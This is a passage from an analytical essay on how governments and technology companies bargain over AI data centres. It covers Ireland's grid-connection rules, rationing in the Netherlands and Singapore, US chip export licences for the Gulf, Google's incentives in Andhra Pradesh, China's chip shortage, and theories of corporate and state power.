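The United States has powers over these companies that their foreign customers lack. Sanctions can make it illegal for an American company to serve a named person, as the ICC case showed. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a US provider to hand over data it stores abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, and the Communications Act lets the president take control of communications networks in wartime.

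Officials still depend on the companies to carry out many of these orders and may have no one to replace them. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to end the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, the only American spacecraft NASA could depend on to send crews to the space station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and the government kept using SpaceX. Neither man carried out his threat, probably because each side could do the other serious harm.

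Other countries have to deal with both the company and its home government. When a member of the British parliament asked how ministers would prevent foreign suppliers from suddenly withdrawing software, the government's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), noted that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking Khan's account. That denial does little to protect against a future withdrawal. If American law required Microsoft to withdraw a service, a British court could order it to honour its contract, but Microsoft would then have to break either British or American law, and most of its property and staff are in the United States.

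## Whether countries bargain from weakness when they seek data centres

A small country with a crowded grid can be in a stronger bargaining position than a rich one with spare power. AI data centres need both electricity and advanced chips. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore ran short of grid capacity or power after the companies had already arrived, and all three then imposed strict terms. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have plenty of energy and money, but they can't buy the best chips unless the US government lets them.

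### Ireland's halt and its terms for reopening

In November 2021 the Irish energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to consider a data centre's location, and whether it could generate its own power or cut its demand, before offering it a connection. In practice this ended new connections around Dublin. The halt held up one planned Amazon site and two Microsoft sites, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and Amazon have had to cancel several new data centers*. ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs* recounts that the government urged companies to build outside the capital and find their own power.

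Growth continued anyway, because companies kept filling sites that already had connections. Data centres used 14 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2021 and 23 per cent in 2025. *Ireland’s data center electricity consumption rises 360% in ten years* (Collins, 2026) reports that data centres are on course to use as much electricity as all the country's homes.

Amazon's cloud business began limiting customers' use of AI chips in its Irish data centres and pointed some of them to Sweden, according to DCD's *AWS restricts data center access in Ireland amid power concerns*. RTÉ reports that Amazon also dropped a plan for a Dublin factory to make and test AI equipment because it was not sure of getting enough power. Ireland therefore also lost an industrial project to a power shortage that data centres, including Amazon's own, had helped to cause.

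Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains the rules the CRU published in December 2025. A data centre that draws more than about 10 MW must provide power plants or batteries, on its site or electrically close to it, that can match its maximum demand. This capacity must take part in the wholesale market, so it can also serve other customers. The data centre can't run at full load until its own supply is ready, and if that supply proves unreliable, the grid operator will reduce its connection capacity. Within six years, the data centre must also match at least 80 per cent of its annual consumption with additional renewable power generated in Ireland.

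A 100 MW data centre running at full load would use 876,000 MWh a year and need new renewable power for 80 per cent of that, or about 701,000 MWh. Generating this much would take about 267 MW of wind capacity, if the wind farms averaged 30 per cent of their maximum output. The American companies made a similar promise about new supply in their Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but Ireland can enforce its version by withholding the grid connection. In return, data centres that comply are exempt from some compulsory cuts during shortages.

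The law firm Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* calls Ireland's policy a "reset of the bargain". The Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables* reports that an industry body welcomed the policy and hoped it would end a four-year de facto moratorium. The industry's willingness to accept an obligation to provide its own power plants suggests that it strongly wanted to stay in Ireland.

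Some investment may still leave Ireland. The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) reported in July that the largest companies were looking elsewhere. In The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026), a lobbyist complained in October that slow grid connections were deterring investment. Lobbyists have an interest in saying this, but Amazon's abandoned factory suggests that the complaint is partly true.

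The new rules may also move the shortage from the electricity grid to the gas network, because many of the new power plants will burn gas. *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites the regulator's estimate that 17 planned data centres would use as much gas as 2.6 million homes, while Ireland has only about 1.8 million occupied homes. The data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. Three environmental groups have sued the regulator, the CRU, arguing that its policy would lock the country into fossil gas (ClientEarth, *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision*, 2026). The High Court began hearing the case in November, and the CRU's lawyers replied that its main job is to protect security of supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*,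 2026).

In *How we all pay for Big Tech*, Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie (2026) call for a moratorium on new data centres in Ireland. They point out that data centres provide about 3,300 permanent jobs, while the health sector employs about 140,000 people and uses about a third as much electricity. Jobs per unit of electricity is a crude measure, since it leaves out taxes and the work that data centres make possible elsewhere. They also argue that a report the government commissioned from the consultancy KPMG credited data centres with economic activity that began long before the data centres existed. If they are right, Irish officials may overestimate what they would lose by refusing data centres, and so settle for less when they bargain.

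Irish officials have another reason for caution. A few American multinationals pay a large share of the country's corporation tax, and some of them also want grid connections.

### Rationing in the Netherlands and Singapore

The Dutch government restricted where companies could build large data centres. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small farming municipality, approved a Meta data centre that would have been the country's largest. Opponents won the local elections three months later, and the Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell Meta the state-owned land it needed. Meta gave up the site in July 2022. By then the government had stopped issuing permits for data centres that covered more than 10 hectares and drew at least 70 MW. It later made the ban permanent but exempted two areas in the north, where Google and Microsoft already had large sites.

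The companies could therefore keep building in the Netherlands, but only where the government had decided there was room. A ban in only one municipality would have left them free to try the next, as many American developers do when a county turns them away.

Singapore went further by making companies compete for permission. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when data centres used about 7 per cent of its electricity. It invited proposals again in 2022 and received more than 20. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 MW in total to four bidders: Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. Their data centres had to use no more than 1.3 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. In December 2025 Singapore offered at least another 200 MW, with the added condition that winners get half their power from green sources.

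Every losing bid improved Singapore's outside option, as a rival offer did in the bargaining model. The government also knew how many companies were interested, which an American county often doesn't know.

Singapore lost some investment as a result. Companies that could not build there went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, which had hardly any data centres in 2021 and soon became one of the fastest-growing markets in Asia. But by late 2024 a Johor state committee had rejected nearly 30 per cent of applications. When one host turns companies away, the next can gain bargaining power if enough of them still want to build.

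Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam also have advantages that a new site can't easily match, such as undersea cables, business customers and a large cluster of data centres. These advantages matter most for services that have to respond quickly to nearby users. A company that only wants to train a model can do it almost anywhere with enough power, so a host that relies on training alone will find it harder to insist on such terms.

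### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE offered nearly everything a data centre needs except the chips. In May 2025 it announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is to build the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to run the first gigawatt. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE.

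Before any of this, G42 had to distance itself from China to reassure Washington. It agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and sold its shares in Chinese firms. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

In return, the UAE hoped for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Reuters reported that G42 would get only a fifth of them and the rest would go to American companies operating in the country. Even these chips needed US export licences, which came slowly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. These would use roughly 70 MW before cooling, little more than 1 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity.

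Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, got permission for the same number. Saudi Arabia had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the pledge to nearly $1 trillion that month. Such promises are easy to make and hard to check, and some of the money would probably have gone to the United States anyway.

The Saudi government is used to spending heavily without waiting for private investors. According to Kalra and colleagues, it has kept funding its planned city of Neom even though the expected cost has reached $1 trillion and private investment has lagged. This willingness to spend helps Saudi Arabia build power plants quickly, but a government known to care more about a project than about its cost will find it hard to negotiate a low price.

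The need for a licence also changes how the gains are divided. Suppose a data centre is worth 100, and nobody gets anything without a deal. If a company and a host can build it on their own and bargain as equals, each gets 50. If the US government must also agree and bargains for its own share, each of the three gets about 33. The host loses a third of its gain even though it has as much energy and money as before. Ireland doesn't have this problem because the United States hasn't required such licences for it.

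Once the chips arrive, the UAE has some of the advantages of a host whose investor has already built, because it could seize the chips. But if it did, it would get no more licences, and chips become outdated within a few years. The Gulf states have also bought shares in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, which should give it some of the profits but very little control.

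### Google's terms in Andhra Pradesh

India shows how a large country can bargain badly when its regions compete. In October 2025 Google announced it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. The data centres there are to reach gigawatt scale.

The state agreed to incentives worth about 220 billion rupees, or $2.5 billion. They included 25 per cent discounts on land and water, free electricity transmission and a refund of the state's share of sales tax. Priyank Kharge, the technology minister of neighbouring Karnataka, publicly listed these terms and questioned whether they were worth it. He has an interest in criticising the deal, because the two states compete for investment. But a subsidy equal to a sixth of the investment is large for a state where income per person is roughly $3,000 a year.

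Andhra Pradesh may still gain. Google could attract other companies to a city with little technology industry, and some of the incentives are taxes the state would never have collected without the project. But although Google wants to serve India's hundreds of millions of internet users, a state that bids against its neighbours gets little leverage from that. In February 2026 the national government added a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from data centres in India. Singapore, where companies have only one government to deal with, asked them to compete for a much smaller amount of power.

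### Whether energy or chips are the scarce input

People who worry about AI companies and energy often assume that electricity is what limits AI. China is a good test of that assumption because its government can build power plants faster than anyone else. Kalra and colleagues write that China has added an average of 50 GW of capacity a year since 2010, compared with about 1 GW a year in the United States.

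Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power each building could use, and looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out what was inside. They estimated that the campus has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

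Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. But SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has the capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100s, about 14 times as much as Horinger. Even at the top of the range for Horinger, Colossus 2 would have eight times as much.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computers use 170 MW of power. To match Colossus 2 with the same chips, Huawei would need about 2.4 GW, only 5 per cent of the generating capacity China adds in an average year. Getting enough chips would be much harder. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. Each does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so all of them together would have provided only about 60 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

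Huawei's chips also need more electricity than H100s for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the earlier estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 real H100s works out at 1.3 kilowatts each. Epoch AI expects the campus's power to double by early 2028 but its computing capacity to grow by only 74 per cent. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets Huawei tolerate inefficient chips, but it doesn't help the company make more of them.

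US export controls are a large part of the reason Huawei trails Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei's main shortage is in the special memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic, arguing that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight or more, and the Council is arguing for keeping the controls, but both put Huawei far behind.

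The shortage could ease in time. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the AI gap with the US. If China gets enough good chips while American companies are still waiting for grid connections, its electricity will become a real advantage.

AI data centres need both electricity and chips, so whichever is scarcer is worth more in a negotiation. If a country has 1,000 MW of spare power but only enough chips to use 200 MW, another power plant won't increase its AI capacity. In the United States, where companies can get chips, people who control grid connections have bargaining power. Gulf countries need energy to take part, but the US government has more control over how much computing gets built there.

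### Why market value is a poor measure of power

People who think companies have overtaken countries often compare a company's stock market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). *Digital Sovereigns* (Bollerman, 2024), a master's thesis on technology companies and states, uses figures that put Microsoft, then worth about $2 trillion, on a par with Canada. The thesis also says that Amazon's market value means it "makes more money than 92% of the world".

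This compares market value, which is what investors would pay today for all of a company's future profits, with GDP, which is what a country produces in one year. It is like comparing the price of a house with somebody's annual salary. Microsoft's revenue in its 2021 financial year was $168 billion, about 8 per cent of Canada's GDP, and even revenue overstates a company's size relative to a country's.

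A company also can't spend its market value, which belongs to its shareholders and may fall by a fifth in a few weeks without any change in its data centres or contracts. Neither market value nor GDP measures what a government can do by law. When Microsoft competed for a share of the 80 MW of new data-centre capacity that Singapore offered in 2023, its market value was about five times Singapore's GDP. Singapore could still set the terms, because it decided who could build there and had other applicants.

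### Companies as powers, or as instruments of states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer gave the best-known account of technology companies as geopolitical powers in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. Bremmer argued that the largest companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space, because they write the rules for what people can do there and governments have trouble enforcing their own. For example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He described an emerging "technopolar" world in which companies increasingly shape world politics alongside states, and some pursue goals that differ from those of their home government.

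If the thesis holds for data centres, companies will negotiate with governments as equals or from a stronger position, and make potential hosts compete with each other. Andhra Pradesh fits this reasonably well, and so does SpaceX's reported decision to cut Ukraine's satellite coverage in 2022. But carmakers also make regions compete for factories, and few people call carmakers sovereign. Ireland and Singapore fit the thesis badly. A data centre ties digital services to a particular site and grid, where governments still have most of their traditional powers.

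Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a different theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments, data and trade tend to grow around a few central points. A state with legal authority over one of those points, and the institutions to use it, can force the companies there to act for it. In Akimitsu's summary, the state can cut adversaries off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect).

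This theory predicts that the US government will decide who gets advanced chips, that Nvidia will have to comply, and that other countries will make political concessions for access. The Gulf deals closely match these predictions. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment to please Washington, and its licence came with reporting requirements, which give American officials information as well as control. Horinger shows what happens to a country that is cut off at a chokepoint. China could afford to pay more for Nvidia's chips, so the main danger there, as with electricity, is a lack of supply rather than a higher price.

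The theory is less useful for explaining how Ireland and Amazon divide the cost of a new power plant, since no state is using a network to coerce anyone. It also tends to assume that companies obey their governments. In April 2025 the US government blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. After lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the government let sales resume that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 for 25 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A company that can help change such an important policy has real influence over its government, though Nvidia still needed permission and had to pay for it.

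Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025 in *The Technopolar Paradox*, which warns that technology companies and the American state are merging their power. This is closer to Farrell and Newman's view, except that it is no longer obvious whether the state is using the companies or the reverse.

### Home states and host states

A government's bargaining power over a company depends a great deal on whether it is the company's home state or only its host. The United States can block Nvidia's exports to any country, while Ireland can refuse Amazon only within its own borders. The US government also has reasons to support the companies abroad that don't apply to a dispute with an Ohio utility, because foreigners bear much of the burden.

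Canada had planned to tax the Canadian digital revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it the day before the first payments were due. The companies had lobbied against the tax for years, but Canada gave way when their home government threatened trade in general. A country that hosts data centres may therefore have a strong position against Google or Amazon but still be weak against the United States.

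A country can also be a host in one part of the industry and a home state in another. The Netherlands hosts American data centres, but it is also home to ASML and has restricted exports of the company's chip-printing machines to China, largely under American pressure. Owning a chokepoint therefore did not make the Netherlands fully independent. China has used its own position more freely. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which many electronic and military products need, and suspended them only after the United States made concessions.

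Most hosts have nothing comparable. Their best protection is probably to bargain over things Washington doesn't control, such as land and grid connections, and to set the same terms for every company so that the United States can't easily call the terms discriminatory. Ireland's rules apply to a data centre regardless of who owns it, whereas Canada's tax had a revenue threshold so high that it fell mainly on American firms.
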